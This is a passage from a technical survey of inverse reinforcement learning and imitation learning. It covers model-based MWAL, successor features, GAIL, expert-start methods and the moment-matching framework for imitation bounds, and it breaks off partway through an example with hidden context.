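In every iteration, the max-margin, projection and MWAL algorithms use the environment's transition probabilities to compute a best response and its feature expectations. LPAL uses the same probabilities in its constraints. The designer of a gridworld can list these probabilities, but nobody knows them for a robot on rough ground or a car among human drivers. In those settings, a learner has at most some recordings, a simulator it can run, or the freedom to try actions in the environment.

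### A model built from the demonstrations

Each step in the expert's recordings includes a state, an action and the next state, so a learner can also estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each action led from one state to another. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to run MWAL on these estimates.

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the recordings, and let Z be the set of pairs with enough visits.
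2. For pairs in Z, set the probability of each next state to its observed frequency.
3. Let every other pair lead to a "dead state", which the agent can never leave.
4. Run MWAL on this model.

The dead state needs the lowest possible value of every feature so that the model is pessimistic. Pairs outside Z are rare in the recordings, so the expert rarely leaves Z, and the expert's value in the model is close to its real value. Any other policy's value in the model is at most slightly above its real value, because the model replaces unknown outcomes with the worst one. A policy that does as well as the expert in the model therefore does nearly as well in reality. The idea goes back to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration, and the proof also uses lemmas from a 2005 paper by Abbeel and Ng.

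The method needs a number of demonstrations of order

|S|³|A|/(8ε³) · ln( |S|³|A|/(δε) ) + |S||A| · ln( 2|S||A|/δ ),

and a pair needs about |S|²/(4ε²) · ln(|S|³|A|/ε) visits to enter Z. With 100 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about ten billion demonstrations and 4.4 million visits. When the transition probabilities are known, the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states at all. The difference is the price of learning how every common action behaves from someone else's recordings.

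The recordings also limit how far the learner can outperform the expert. Suppose the expert in the three-action example always plays C. Always playing A half the time and always playing B the other half would beat the expert by 5 on both features, so v* = 5. But the recordings never show where A and B lead, so the estimated model sends both to the dead state and the learner plays C. The v* in the guarantee must therefore be the game value of the estimated model, which is zero here. The expert at (5,3) tries all three actions, so the learner can still find (6,4) from its recordings. A deterministic expert shows only one action in each state, so the learner can do little except copy it.

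A learner that can act in the environment can fill these gaps itself, and the opposite assumption then works better. An optimistic learner treats a rarely tried action as if it were very good, so it tries the action and finds out whether it is. Moulin and colleagues' method for linear MDPs, described with the linear programs, explores in this way. Optimism is suitable only where the learner can make mistakes safely, which may not be the case on a public road.

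### Feature expectations from recorded data

A learner that can run a policy can estimate its feature expectations by averaging. It can also estimate them without running the policy, using recordings of other policies. The method learns the expected discounted total of each feature from every state-action pair onwards, a quantity called the successor features:

ψ(s,a) = E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting with s₀ = s and a₀ = a and following π afterwards.

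The first term is known, and the rest is the same quantity one step later, so

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[ ψ(s′,a′) ],

where the environment determines s′ and the policy chooses a′. Temporal-difference learning turns this equation into an update. For each recorded step from s to s′ under action a, it draws an action a′ from π and moves the estimate of ψ(s,a) towards φ(s,a) + γψ(s′,a′). The recording supplies only the next state, so it doesn't matter who chose the recorded action or why.

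The recordings of the expert at (5,3) contain all three actions, so the learner can find the feature expectations of a policy π that always plays A, even though nobody ever played it. Starting from zero, successive full updates give ψ(A) = (1,0), (1.9,0), (2.71,0) and so on towards (10,0), passing 90 percent of that value after 22 updates. For B, ψ converges to (0,1) + 0.9·(10,0) = (9,1), the result of playing B once and then always A.

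Averaging ψ over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives μ(π). Recordings contain few starting states, however, and Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use an identity that brings in the other states too. Let v(s) be the average of ψ(s,a) over π's actions in s. Along any recorded run,

v(s₀) = [v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + γ²[v(s₂) − γv(s₃)] + …,

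because everything after the first term cancels. The identity holds whichever policy produced the run. It does require the weights 1, γ, γ², …, which make early steps count more. If every step in a long run counts equally, the formula gives the average of v over all recorded states, which can be quite different from its average over starting states. The pseudocode by Jain and colleagues draws random batches from past experience and does not mention such weights.

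The successor features also give a policy's value under every linear reward, since the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards is w·ψ(s,a). When the weights change, only this dot product has to be recomputed. But the accuracy of the estimates depends on which actions the recordings cover. If no recording contains action a in state s, ψ(s,a) is either never updated or estimated by a neural network from similar state-action pairs.

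### Policy gradients against the worst-case weights

Temporal-difference learning estimates the feature expectations, but finding the best response still requires a complete run of reinforcement learning for each new reward. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) replaces each complete run with a small improvement to a single policy. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the connection strengths of a neural network. The paper's simplest algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, repeats the following steps.

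1. Run the current policy several times and average its feature totals to estimate μ(π).
2. Set w = (μ̂_E − μ̂(π)) / ‖μ̂_E − μ̂(π)‖₂.
3. Estimate how the policy's value under w changes with θ.
4. Take a small step in the direction that increases this value.

Step 2 chooses the allowed weights under which the learner trails the expert by most, which is the direction the projection algorithm uses too. Step 3 uses the policy gradient formula,

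∇V = E[ Σ_t γᵗ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · Q(s_t,a_t) ],

where Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and following π afterwards. The formula makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Transition probabilities don't appear in it because they don't depend on θ, so sample runs are enough.

Step 3 holds the weights w fixed, although they change as the policy changes. Because w already maximises the gap, a small change in w has no first-order effect on it, so the gradient is exactly the same as if the change in w were included.

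Suppose the learner in the three-action example starts by playing each action a third of the time, which gives feature expectations of (3.33, 3.33). The expert's are (5, 3), so w is about (0.98, −0.20). Under these weights, A is worth more than the average action and B and C are worth less, so the step makes A more likely and the other two less likely. The learner adjusts a single policy, whose feature expectations move inside the triangle, and has no collection of policies to mix afterwards.

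The drawback is that small steps can end at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a large one would. Suppose a car reaches a good petrol station by turning left twice and a poor one by turning right twice, and reaches no station otherwise. The only feature is the quality of the station, 1 for the good one and ½ for the poor one. The expert always goes to the good one. If the junctions look the same to the policy, it has a single probability p of turning left, and its expected feature total (ignoring discounting) is

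p² + ½(1 − p)².

This increases with p only if p is above 1/3. A learner that starts with p = 0.2 will turn right more and more often and end up at the poor station.

Ho and colleagues tested whether local optima hurt IM-REINFORCE on grids of 64 by 64 cells, where LPAL finds the global optimum. IM-REINFORCE's policies achieved at least 98 percent of the performance of LPAL's. They computed IM-REINFORCE's gradients exactly with value iteration, which needs the transition probabilities, so the test is better evidence about local optima than about learning without a model. On a larger grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took 10 on average.

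Without a model, gradient estimates from sample runs are noisy, and one bad step can ruin a policy. Ho and colleagues' second algorithm, IM-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization, which limits how much the action probabilities change in each step, on average over the visited states. Within a step, IM-TRPO recomputes the worst-case weights for each candidate policy by reweighting existing runs instead of making new ones. An iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, no longer than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same method. In a task where an agent had to catch some moving targets and avoid others, with up to 102 sensor readings, IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly, while IM-REINFORCE learned far more slowly.

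They also tested IM-TRPO on simulated highway driving. The policy received 610 numbers from simulated range sensors and the car's own motion. The comparison method, by Levine and Koltun, had complete information about the state and the dynamics. The table gives average speeds in kilometres per hour.

| Driving style | Human | Levine and Koltun | IM-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
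| Evasive | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| Tailgating | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the learned behaviour resembled the human's qualitatively and quantitatively. That seems generous for the evasive style, in which the learned policy drove 26 percent slower than the human. In the tailgating style, the human spent 99.5 seconds behind other cars, compared with 71.4 for IM-TRPO. Still, the algorithm learned from partial observations without a model of the environment.

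### A classifier instead of features

All these methods need a list of features and can distinguish the learner from the expert only by the totals of those features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), removed the need for this list. GAIL trains a neural network D that reads a state-action pair and outputs the probability that it came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner's reward for a pair is −log D(s,a), which is high when D gives a low probability that the pair came from the learner.

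GAIL repeatedly runs the policy, adjusts D to separate the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's slightly better, and takes a trust-region step on the policy under the new reward. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

If the classifier is as good as possible, its output is

D(s,a) = x_π(s,a) / ( x_π(s,a) + x_E(s,a) ),

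where x_π and x_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. The table applies this to the learner in the first section that plays A, B and C 20, 70 and 10 percent of the time. The last column is the reward from the worst-case linear weights, (0.6, −0.8).

| Action | Learner | Expert | D | GAIL's reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 0.29 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
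| B | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.36 | −0.8 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 |

Both rewards favour A and discourage B. GAIL's reward also strongly favours C, which has no features, because the learner plays it half as often as the expert does. Once the learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's, D is ½ everywhere and every action earns the same reward, 0.69.

If the classifier is the best possible at each point, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if they are identical. A learner that reduces this divergence to zero has the same value as the expert under any reward function, linear or not, and copies all of the expert's faults.

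Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly would be a poor goal if the learner assumed that the expert visits only the recorded state-action pairs. In a large environment, the recordings contain hardly any of the pairs that the expert would visit in the long run, so a perfect classifier could attribute every unrecorded pair to the learner. GAIL avoids this only to the extent that its network treats similar pairs alike. Feature matching generalises to similar pairs through the features that the designer chose.

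Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks against behavioural cloning and the linear method from the paper with Gupta. They ran the linear method with both Abbeel and Ng's weights and Syed and Schapire's. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, and each recording had about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance. Both versions of the linear method did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged "ant". On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

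GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as many as reinforcement learning had used to train the experts from the true reward. They suggested starting from a cloned policy to shorten training.

### The cost of searching

An imitation method that practises this much seems wasteful, since the expert has already shown the learner what to do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use a tree-shaped MDP to explain why so much practice is needed. At every step the learner has |A| actions, each leading to a different new state, and the expert always takes the rightmost branch. A learner that looks for the best response to a reward may have to search all |A|^T possible paths of T steps.

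Behavioural cloning is a much smaller problem because the learner is given the expert's state at each level of the tree and only chooses one of the |A| branches there, which makes |A|·T options in total. With four actions and 20 steps, that is 80 options, compared with about 1.1 trillion paths through the tree.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why a reward that favours the expert's path can fail to lead the learner along it. Even if the reward is high along that path and low everywhere else, a standard learner has to try the other paths to find this out, because a branch with a low reward now might lead to a high one later.

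Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a lower bound. For the standard game-playing algorithms, there is an MDP where getting within half of the expert's optimal value takes on the order of |A|^T interactions. The bound holds whether the policy responds fully to slowly changing weights, as in MWAL, or the weights respond fully to a slowly changing policy. Small gradient steps don't avoid the search either, because they only use information about paths the policy already sometimes takes.

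The more favourable guarantees for optimistic exploration are consistent with this, because those bounds grow with the number of states or features, and the tree has about |A|^T states. A linear MDP with few features can't, in general, contain such a tree, because its next-state probabilities must be linear in those features.

### Starting from the expert's states

In the tree, the recordings show which states a good policy passes through, which is the information the search lacks. The 2023 paper uses those states as starting points. Its first algorithm, MMDP, works backwards from the last step.

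1. Put the learner in states that the expert visited at the last step, and choose a policy for that step alone.
2. Go back one step. Put the learner in states the expert visited then, try random actions there, and follow the policies already chosen until the end.
3. Choose the policy for this step that keeps the largest gap to the expert, over all allowed rewards, as small as possible.
4. Repeat until the first step.

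At each level of the tree, the learner now compares only |A| branches. In general, each step of MMDP takes on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions, times a logarithm that depends on how many policies and rewards the algorithm considers. With four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 13 million interactions per step and 256 million in total, before constants and logarithms, while the tree has 1.1 trillion paths. With 10 steps, MMDP's total is 16 million, but the tree has only about a million paths.

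The second algorithm, NRMM, produces one stationary policy instead of a sequence of policies. It picks a time at random and puts the learner in a state the expert visited at that time. The learner takes a random action and then follows the current policy. A no-regret algorithm updates the policy from all the results so far.

Both algorithms avoid the exponential search but lose some accuracy. If the average training error is ε, the gap to the expert can be of order εT², as Swamy and colleagues show, compared with εT for ordinary reward matching. The learner practises only from the expert's states, so it doesn't learn how to act in the states its own mistakes lead to.

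Behavioural cloning has the same worst case, but MMDP can do better because its trial runs show the consequences of its actions. For example, in a corridor with three rows, the goal might be to stay out of the bottom row, with an expert who always stays in the middle. The learned policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, and the policies for later steps go straight. A cloned first step stays in the middle, so every slip puts the agent in the bottom row and loses the reward for the rest of the run. MMDP chooses the policy for the first step after the later ones, and its trial runs show that moving up first is safer, since a slip then leads only to the middle row.

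The paper's practical method, FILTER, starts the learner from one of the expert's states with probability α and from the usual starting state otherwise. Its best policy has a gap of at most the smaller of the two bounds, but the errors in those bounds depend on α, and Swamy and colleagues could not prove much more about the mixture. They tested FILTER on simulated locomotion and maze tasks with 25 demonstrations, averaging over ten runs. In the locomotion tasks, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because plain cloning would otherwise match the expert with that many demonstrations. In four of the five environments, FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions than the same method without expert starts. Starting from expert states half of the time worked best for locomotion, and doing so every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest.

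FILTER requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, and a physical robot can't be put instantly into the middle of a stride, at the right speed, thousands of times. Two papers from 2024 look for other ways to use the expert's states. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* adds the expert's recorded steps to the learner's store of experience, so the learner can learn which states are valuable without having to find them. It also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of an expert state, because the learner's own next action may still be bad. The paper reports much faster learning on standard simulated locomotion tasks.

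*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests making the learner's value estimates pessimistic outside the states that the expert visits. This discourages the learner from trying the other branches of the tree, much as the dead state discouraged MWAL from using actions missing from the recordings. It helps only if the expert's states are worth staying in and, like the dead state, it makes the learner less likely to find a policy better than the expert's.

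### Successor feature matching

Adversarial methods such as GAIL also often need several tricks to keep training stable, because the classifier and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Jain and colleagues avoid training a classifier by returning to feature matching. Their method, successor feature matching (SFM), combines the temporal-difference estimates and the policy gradient from earlier in this section. Each round has five steps.

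1. Run the policy for a while and add the results to the store of past experience.
2. Update ψ with a temporal-difference step.
3. Estimate μ(π) from the store and set w = μ̂_E − μ̂(π).
4. Adjust the policy so that its actions have a higher w·ψ(s,a) in the stored states.
5. Update the features φ, which are the output of a neural network.

Jain and colleagues call the method non-adversarial because it computes the weights directly from a formula instead of training a second network to learn them. The weights are still those under which the learner does worst, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithms. Ho and colleagues already had such a formula in 2016. SFM improves on their method mainly by learning from old experience as well as new, and by using ψ both for the feature expectations that determine w and, multiplied by w, for the action values that the policy gradient needs. SFM therefore doesn't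 have to learn new action values from scratch when w changes.

If the features depend only on the state, the method doesn't need the expert's actions. It could then learn from motion-capture data or from a person moving a robot by hand. Behavioural cloning can't use such data directly because they don't include the robot's commands.

The experiments used ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies have to walk, run or stand. Jain and colleagues trained an expert for a million steps on the true reward and gave each learner a single 1,000-step recording of the expert. Each learner then trained for a million steps, with ten random seeds per task. Jain and colleagues compared SFM with cloning and IQ-Learn, which received the expert's actions, and with three adversarial methods that used only states. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, SFM's mean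 score was 16 percent higher than the competitors'.

Even one recording contains many strides, because it covers 1,000 steps of walking. Jain and colleagues implemented two of the adversarial baselines themselves, because they knew of no official code for one and adapted the other to use only states. When they replaced the policy optimiser with an older, weaker one, SFM did almost as well as before, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

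They also compared ways of learning the features φ. The best one trained φ to help predict the next state from the current state's features and the action. Random features worked well on the four-legged tasks but poorly on the others. Features trained adversarially, to separate the learner from the expert, did well but needed the stabilising tricks that the method was meant to avoid.

IQ-Learn, from 2021, also works without an adversary. It directly learns the expert's action values, from which a reward can be recovered. Swamy and colleagues objected in 2023 that action values mix the reward with the environment's dynamics, so recordings of similar goals in different environments may not give consistent rewards. SFM separates the two using weights w and successor features ψ, though its features also come from one particular environment.

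Jain and colleagues note that SFM faces the same exploration difficulty as other inverse reinforcement learning methods, and they suggest combining it with expert starts. The SFM learners also trained for as many steps as their experts had, so in these experiments, as with GAIL, the demonstration replaced the reward function but did not reduce the amount of training.

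## Moment matching as a general account of imitation

Abbeel and Ng's learner matches the expert's k feature totals, a behavioural clone copies the expert's actions, and GAIL tries to match the expert's whole occupancy measure. In 2021 Swamy and colleagues put all three into one framework, in which each method matches the learner's moments to the expert's. A moment is the expected value of a function, so feature expectations are moments. The methods differ in which functions they use and whose states they average over.

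Tasks in this section last T steps, with undiscounted rewards between −1 and 1. J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and the imitation gap is J(π_E) − J(π), where π_E is the expert's policy.

### From k features to a class of functions

Let F be any set of functions of a state and an action. If the true reward is in F, then the imitation gap is one of the differences on the right-hand side here, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

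J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f in F of ( E_E[ Σ f(s_t,a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ f(s_t,a_t) ] ).

E_E averages over the expert's runs and E_π over the learner's. A learner that matches every moment in F therefore gets the same expected reward as the expert, without knowing which function in F is the reward.

The largest difference between the averages of a function under two probability distributions is called an integral probability metric (IPM):

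IPM(P₁,P₂) = max over f in F of ( E_{P₁}[f] − E_{P₂}[f] ).

Different sets F give different metrics. Feature matching uses the functions w·φ with bounded weights. Dividing each occupancy measure by its total, 1/(1 − γ), gives a probability distribution. For a given w, the difference between the expert's and the learner's expected values of w·φ is then (1 − γ) w·(μ_E − μ(π)). If ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the largest difference is (1 − γ) times the Euclidean distance between the feature expectations, and if ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, it is (1 − γ) times the largest gap in a single feature. Syed and Schapire's non-negative weights also fit the inequality, but their set of functions doesn't contain −f for every f, so the largest difference can be negative, which is how their learner can beat the expert.

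In the first section, the expert at (5,3) and a learner that played A 20 percent of the time, B 70 percent and C 10 percent could differ in value by at most 4 or 5, depending on the limit on the weights. Allowing every reward function with values between −1 and 1 raises the largest difference to 8.

| Functions in F | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| w·φ with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 4 |
| w·φ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 5 |
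| Every function between −1 and 1 | 8 |

The last row comes from a function that is 1 for A and C and −1 for B. No linear reward can reproduce this function because C has no features. A larger class protects the learner against more rewards, but the learner must then estimate more moments from the same recordings.

An IPM is linear in f, so a learner can estimate it with plain averages. Some other distance measures lack this property. ValueDICE, an imitation method from 2019, has to estimate the average of an exponential, which a few unusual samples can dominate. Swamy and colleagues suggest this may be why it sometimes does worse than cloning.

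### Three ways to write the imitation gap

Matching the moments of the reward means comparing what the learner and the expert do in their own runs:

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_E[ Σ r(s_t,a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ r(s_t,a_t) ].

The gap can also be written with action values. Let Q^π(s,a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let V^π(s) be its average over π's own actions. (The state includes the step number, since the remaining reward depends on it.) Along any run of the expert's, the sum of V^π(s_t) − V^π(s_{t+1}) over all steps collapses to V^π(s₁), because V^π is zero after the last step. The average of V^π(s₁) is J(π), since both policies start from the same distribution. Subtracting it from the expert's total reward gives

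J(π_E) − J(π) = E_E[ Σ ( r(s_t,a_t) + V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) ) ] = E_E[ Σ ( Q^π(s_t,a_t) − V^π(s_t) ) ].

This is the performance difference lemma. It compares the expert's actions with the learner's in the expert's states, using the learner's action values. Swapping the two policies and changing the sign gives another version:

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_π[ Σ ( V^E(s_t) − Q^E(s_t,a_t) ) ].

This expression uses the learner's states and the expert's action values. All three expressions equal the gap exactly. Because r, Q^π and Q^E are unknown, the learner minimizes the worst-case gap over a class of functions that contains the right one. Swamy and colleagues call the three kinds of moments "reward", "off-Q" and "on-Q".

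| Moments | Whose states | Needs the environment | Needs an expert who answers queries | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Each policy's own | Yes | No | Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, maximum margin planning, GAIL |
| Off-Q | The expert's | No | No | Behavioural cloning, ValueDICE |
| On-Q | The learner's | Yes | Yes | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

The learner has to run its own policy or use a model of the environment to compute that policy's reward moments. Matching off-Q moments requires only recordings of the expert, but the moment class has to contain the action values of any policy the learner might try, under any allowed reward. Those values depend on the environment's dynamics, so this class can be far more complicated than the class of rewards. The on-Q class has to contain only the expert policy's action values, but matching on-Q moments requires someone to say what the expert would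 do in states the learner reaches.

Cloning controls the off-Q moments even though its objective doesn't include action values. Any function f has the same value for the clone and the expert when they choose the same action in a state, so if f lies between −½ and ½, its averages over their actions differ by at most the probability that they disagree. A clone with a small error rate in the expert's states therefore has small off-Q errors for all such functions at once. DAgger controls the on-Q moments in the same way, because it retrains on the expert's answers from all the states its policies have visited.

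### The bounds

Swamy and colleagues treat each case as a game like the one in Syed and Schapire's work, in which an adversary picks f and the learner picks a policy. They scale the functions to lie between −½ and ½, which means dividing rewards by 2 and action values by 2T. Writing f(s,π) for the average of f over π's actions in s, the payoffs are

U₁ = (1/T) ( E_π[ Σ f(s_t,a_t) ] − E_E[ Σ f(s_t,a_t) ] ) for reward moments,

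U₂ = (1/T) E_E[ Σ ( f(s_t,π) − f(s_t,a_t) ) ] for off-Q moments,

U₃ = (1/T) E_π[ Σ ( f(s_t,a_t) − f(s_t,π_E) ) ] for on-Q moments.

The learner wants a small payoff, and copying the expert would make it zero whatever the adversary does. Suppose an algorithm finds a policy whose payoff, whatever the adversary does, is at most ε times the largest payoff possible in that game.

For reward moments, the adversary can choose f = −r/2. Putting this into U₁ gives the imitation gap divided by 2T. The largest possible payoff is 1, so

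J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2εT.

For off-Q moments, the adversary can choose f = −Q^π/(2T), and by the performance difference lemma U₂ is then the gap divided by 2T². The largest possible payoff is again 1, so

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2εT².

For on-Q moments, f = −Q^E/(2T) also makes the payoff equal to the gap divided by 2T². But this game has a smaller scale if no single action can cost the expert much. Let H be the largest difference, over all states, actions and allowed rewards, between the expert's value for an action and its average value for its own actions. After scaling, no payoff can exceed H/(2T), so the algorithm's payoff is at most εH/(2T) and

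J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ εHT.

These bounds hold for any algorithm that solves the game to this accuracy, and the number of states doesn't appear in them.

### The cliff

A small example shows that the powers of T in the first two bounds are necessary. An agent starts at the top of a cliff, where it can stay or step off. Once at the bottom, it can't leave. It gets a reward of −1 for stepping off and −1 for every time step it spends at the bottom. The expert never steps off.

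Suppose a learner steps off at the first step with probability ε and otherwise behaves like the expert. Its distribution over states and actions differs from the expert's by ε at every step, so U₁ is at most ε. The fall reduces the return by T, so the imitation gap is εT, half the upper bound.

In the off-Q game, a learner can do much worse with the same error. Suppose it steps off at the first step with probability εT. Error is measured only at the expert's states, which are all at the top, so the disagreement is εT at the first step and zero at the others, which averages to ε. The learner's gap is εT², again half the upper bound.

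With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the reward-matching learner loses 0.1 on average and the off-Q learner loses 10. A fall counts toward the reward moments at every later step that the learner spends at the bottom, but it counts toward the off-Q moments only once.

Swamy and colleagues prove a lower bound of order εT for on-Q moments. The cliff example gives a stronger bound if the adversary can use any reward between −1 and 1. The learner that steps off with probability εT also has an on-Q error of ε, because even the expert could do no better from the bottom, so querying the expert there doesn't help. Since H is 2T here, the gap of εT² is half of εHT.

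### Recoverability

H measures recoverability, which is how much total reward one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Swamy and colleagues call a problem H-recoverable if this loss is always below H. If the expert can return the agent to the usual distribution of states within h steps of any action, H is at most 2h, because rewards at any one step differ by at most 2. For example, a driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane can usually steer back in a few steps. With h = 5 and T = 1,000, the bound is 10,000ε for on-Q moments and 2,000,000ε for off-Q moments.

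Recoverability also depends on the class of rewards. If no reward in the class depends on whether the agent is at the top or the bottom of the cliff, a fall barely reduces the total reward and H is small, even though the fall is just as permanent.

Another example from the 2021 paper shows that matching reward moments doesn't avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes, even though the bound for reward moments is the same whatever H is. An agent tries to stay on a unicycle. In the upright state, one action keeps it upright and the other makes it fall. After a fall, the only action does nothing. Each step on the ground gives a reward of −1. The expert never falls. The learner picks the wrong action with probability κ whenever it is upright, so its classification error is κ in the upright state and zero on the ground. The table gives the results for κ = 0.001.

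| Steps T | Imitation gap | Gap per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 18.6 | 0.093 |
| 400 | 70.2 | 0.175 |

The gap nearly quadruples when T doubles. This is consistent with the bound for reward moments because the learner's reward-moment error, given in the last column, also grows with T. To keep that error at a fixed ε, the learner has to reduce κ roughly in proportion to 1/T. The kind of moment determines how well the game's error reflects the harm a mistake does, but a learner still has to avoid mistakes it can't undo.

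### Why the bounds do not rank the algorithms

The ε in each bound is the error in solving a particular game, as a fraction of that game's largest payoff, so it can differ among the three. The bounds therefore don't establish that reward matching beats DAgger and DAgger beats cloning, even when H is between 2 and 2T. If each error is measured in units of reward instead, all three bounds limit the gap to T times the average error per step. The factors 2, 2T and H convert ε into those units.

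The errors also have different causes. Reward matching may require an exponentially long search, as in the tree example from the previous section, while cloning requires only supervised learning. With T = 100, a reward-matching learner with ε = 0.01 and a clone with ε = 0.0001 have the same bound, 2. It may well be easier to train the clone to an error of 0.0001 than the reward-matching learner to an error of 0.01.

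Foster and colleagues' result on cloning, described in the section on demonstrations, illustrates this. The usual analysis allows a clone on the cliff to fall with probability T·ln|Π|/m, where Π is the set of candidate policies and m is the number of demonstrations. A clone trained by maximum likelihood falls with probability only of order ln|Π|/m, so it loses at most about T·ln|Π|/m. In the off-Q game, this means that ε shrinks as tasks get longer, which removes one factor of T from the bound.

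For a deterministic expert, DAgger guarantees a gap of order H·T·ln|Π|/m, where H is defined using only the true reward. If H is 1, this is no better than cloning's guarantee. Recoverability therefore doesn't explain DAgger's practical advantage in the setting Foster and colleagues study, where one rule covers all steps and Π contains the expert's policy.

Recoverability does help when the expert randomises. The gap of a maximum-likelihood clone then includes the term σ√(ln|Π|/m), where σ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), which analyses the training of language models by a teacher model, gives the bound σ² ≤ H²T. If H = 1 and T = 100, σ is at most 10, but without recoverability it could be as large as 100.

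### Solving the games

Swamy and colleagues describe two general ways to solve the games. In the dual approach, the adversary updates f with a no-regret algorithm and the learner plays a best response, as in MWAL. The learner's policy can then jump back and forth, as MWAL's did between always-A and always-B in the three-action example. Swamy and colleagues add a small bonus for random behaviour, which lets them extract a single policy at the end.

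In the primal approach, the learner updates its policy with a no-regret algorithm and the adversary plays the best response. The expert's policy would have a payoff of zero against every f, so the no-regret property makes the learner's average payoff at most ε after enough rounds. At least one of its policies does as well as the average, and the algorithm returns the best one. Either approach needs a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, T and the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions. Each round may still require a lot of computation, because in the reward game, finding the learner's best response is a full reinforcement learning problem.

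They also propose three practical algorithms, one for each kind of moment.

- AdVIL (adversarial value-moment imitation learning) uses off-Q moments. One neural network represents f and another the policy. Both train on the expert's recordings, f to increase the average of f(s,π) − f(s,a) and the policy to reduce it. The learning rate for f is a hundred times higher, so that f stays close to a best response.
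- AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning) uses reward moments. It doesn't train a network for f, because a formula gives the best update. The learner gets a positive reward near the expert's recorded state-action pairs and a negative one near those from its own earlier runs, and a standard reinforcement learning method then improves the policy. An earlier method, SQIL, is the special case that never updates the reward.
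- DAeQuIL uses on-Q moments. It starts from a clone, runs the policy and asks the expert for its actions in the states reached. It then finds the f that best separates the learner's actions from the expert's and adds it to a growing list of losses, one for each round. The next policy minimises the total. DAgger uses the same loop with one fixed loss.

DAeQuIL doesn't exactly solve the on-Q game, because it averages over the states that its past policies reached instead of the states that its current policy reaches. Swamy and colleagues show that it keeps the guarantee if the learner can copy the expert, or nearly match the expert's moments in all the states that the learner's policies might reach.

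They tested AdVIL and AdRIL on a simulated cheetah and four-legged ant, running each algorithm five times. AdVIL performed as well as cloning and ValueDICE on most tasks and needed about a tenth of ValueDICE's computation. It could collapse if training went on too long, though sudden jumps in the policy's loss were a warning sign. AdRIL did better than GAIL on both tasks, and on the cheetah it needed far fewer recordings than cloning to find a good policy. It was sensitive to how often it updated the reward.

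These tasks are a weak test of the theory. With 25 recordings, cloning scored 2,083 on the cheetah against the expert's 2,154, and 2,526 on the ant against 2,585. Cloning is the method with the T² bound, and it came within 4 percent of the expert on both tasks, so compounding errors can't have been much of a problem.

DAeQuIL was tested on a drone flying through a forest, where the expert swerved around trees in either direction. Cloning with a squared-error loss predicts the average of the expert's headings, which points straight at the tree, and DAgger with the same loss crashed too. DAeQuIL was given two moments to match, a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading. The expert made large changes whenever the warning was on, so the learner did the same and got much further into the forest. Well-chosen moments can therefore leave out irrelevant parts of the expert's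 behaviour. But the designers chose these moments knowing what mattered, and a clone that could represent two separate headings might not have crashed either. On a moon-landing task, where cloning nearly solved the problem, DAeQuIL and DAgger did equally well.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

So far the learner has been able to copy the expert in principle. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the expert knows something the learner can't observe, such as the target running speed. This hidden context stays the same throughout an episode, so a learner that remembers its history may be able to work it out.

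The simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct. The expert knows which and pulls it, say, 90 percent of the time, and otherwise pulls another at random. Each pull gives a plus or a minus, and this signal is misleading 30 percent of the time. A learner with no information pulls lever 1 and gets a minus.

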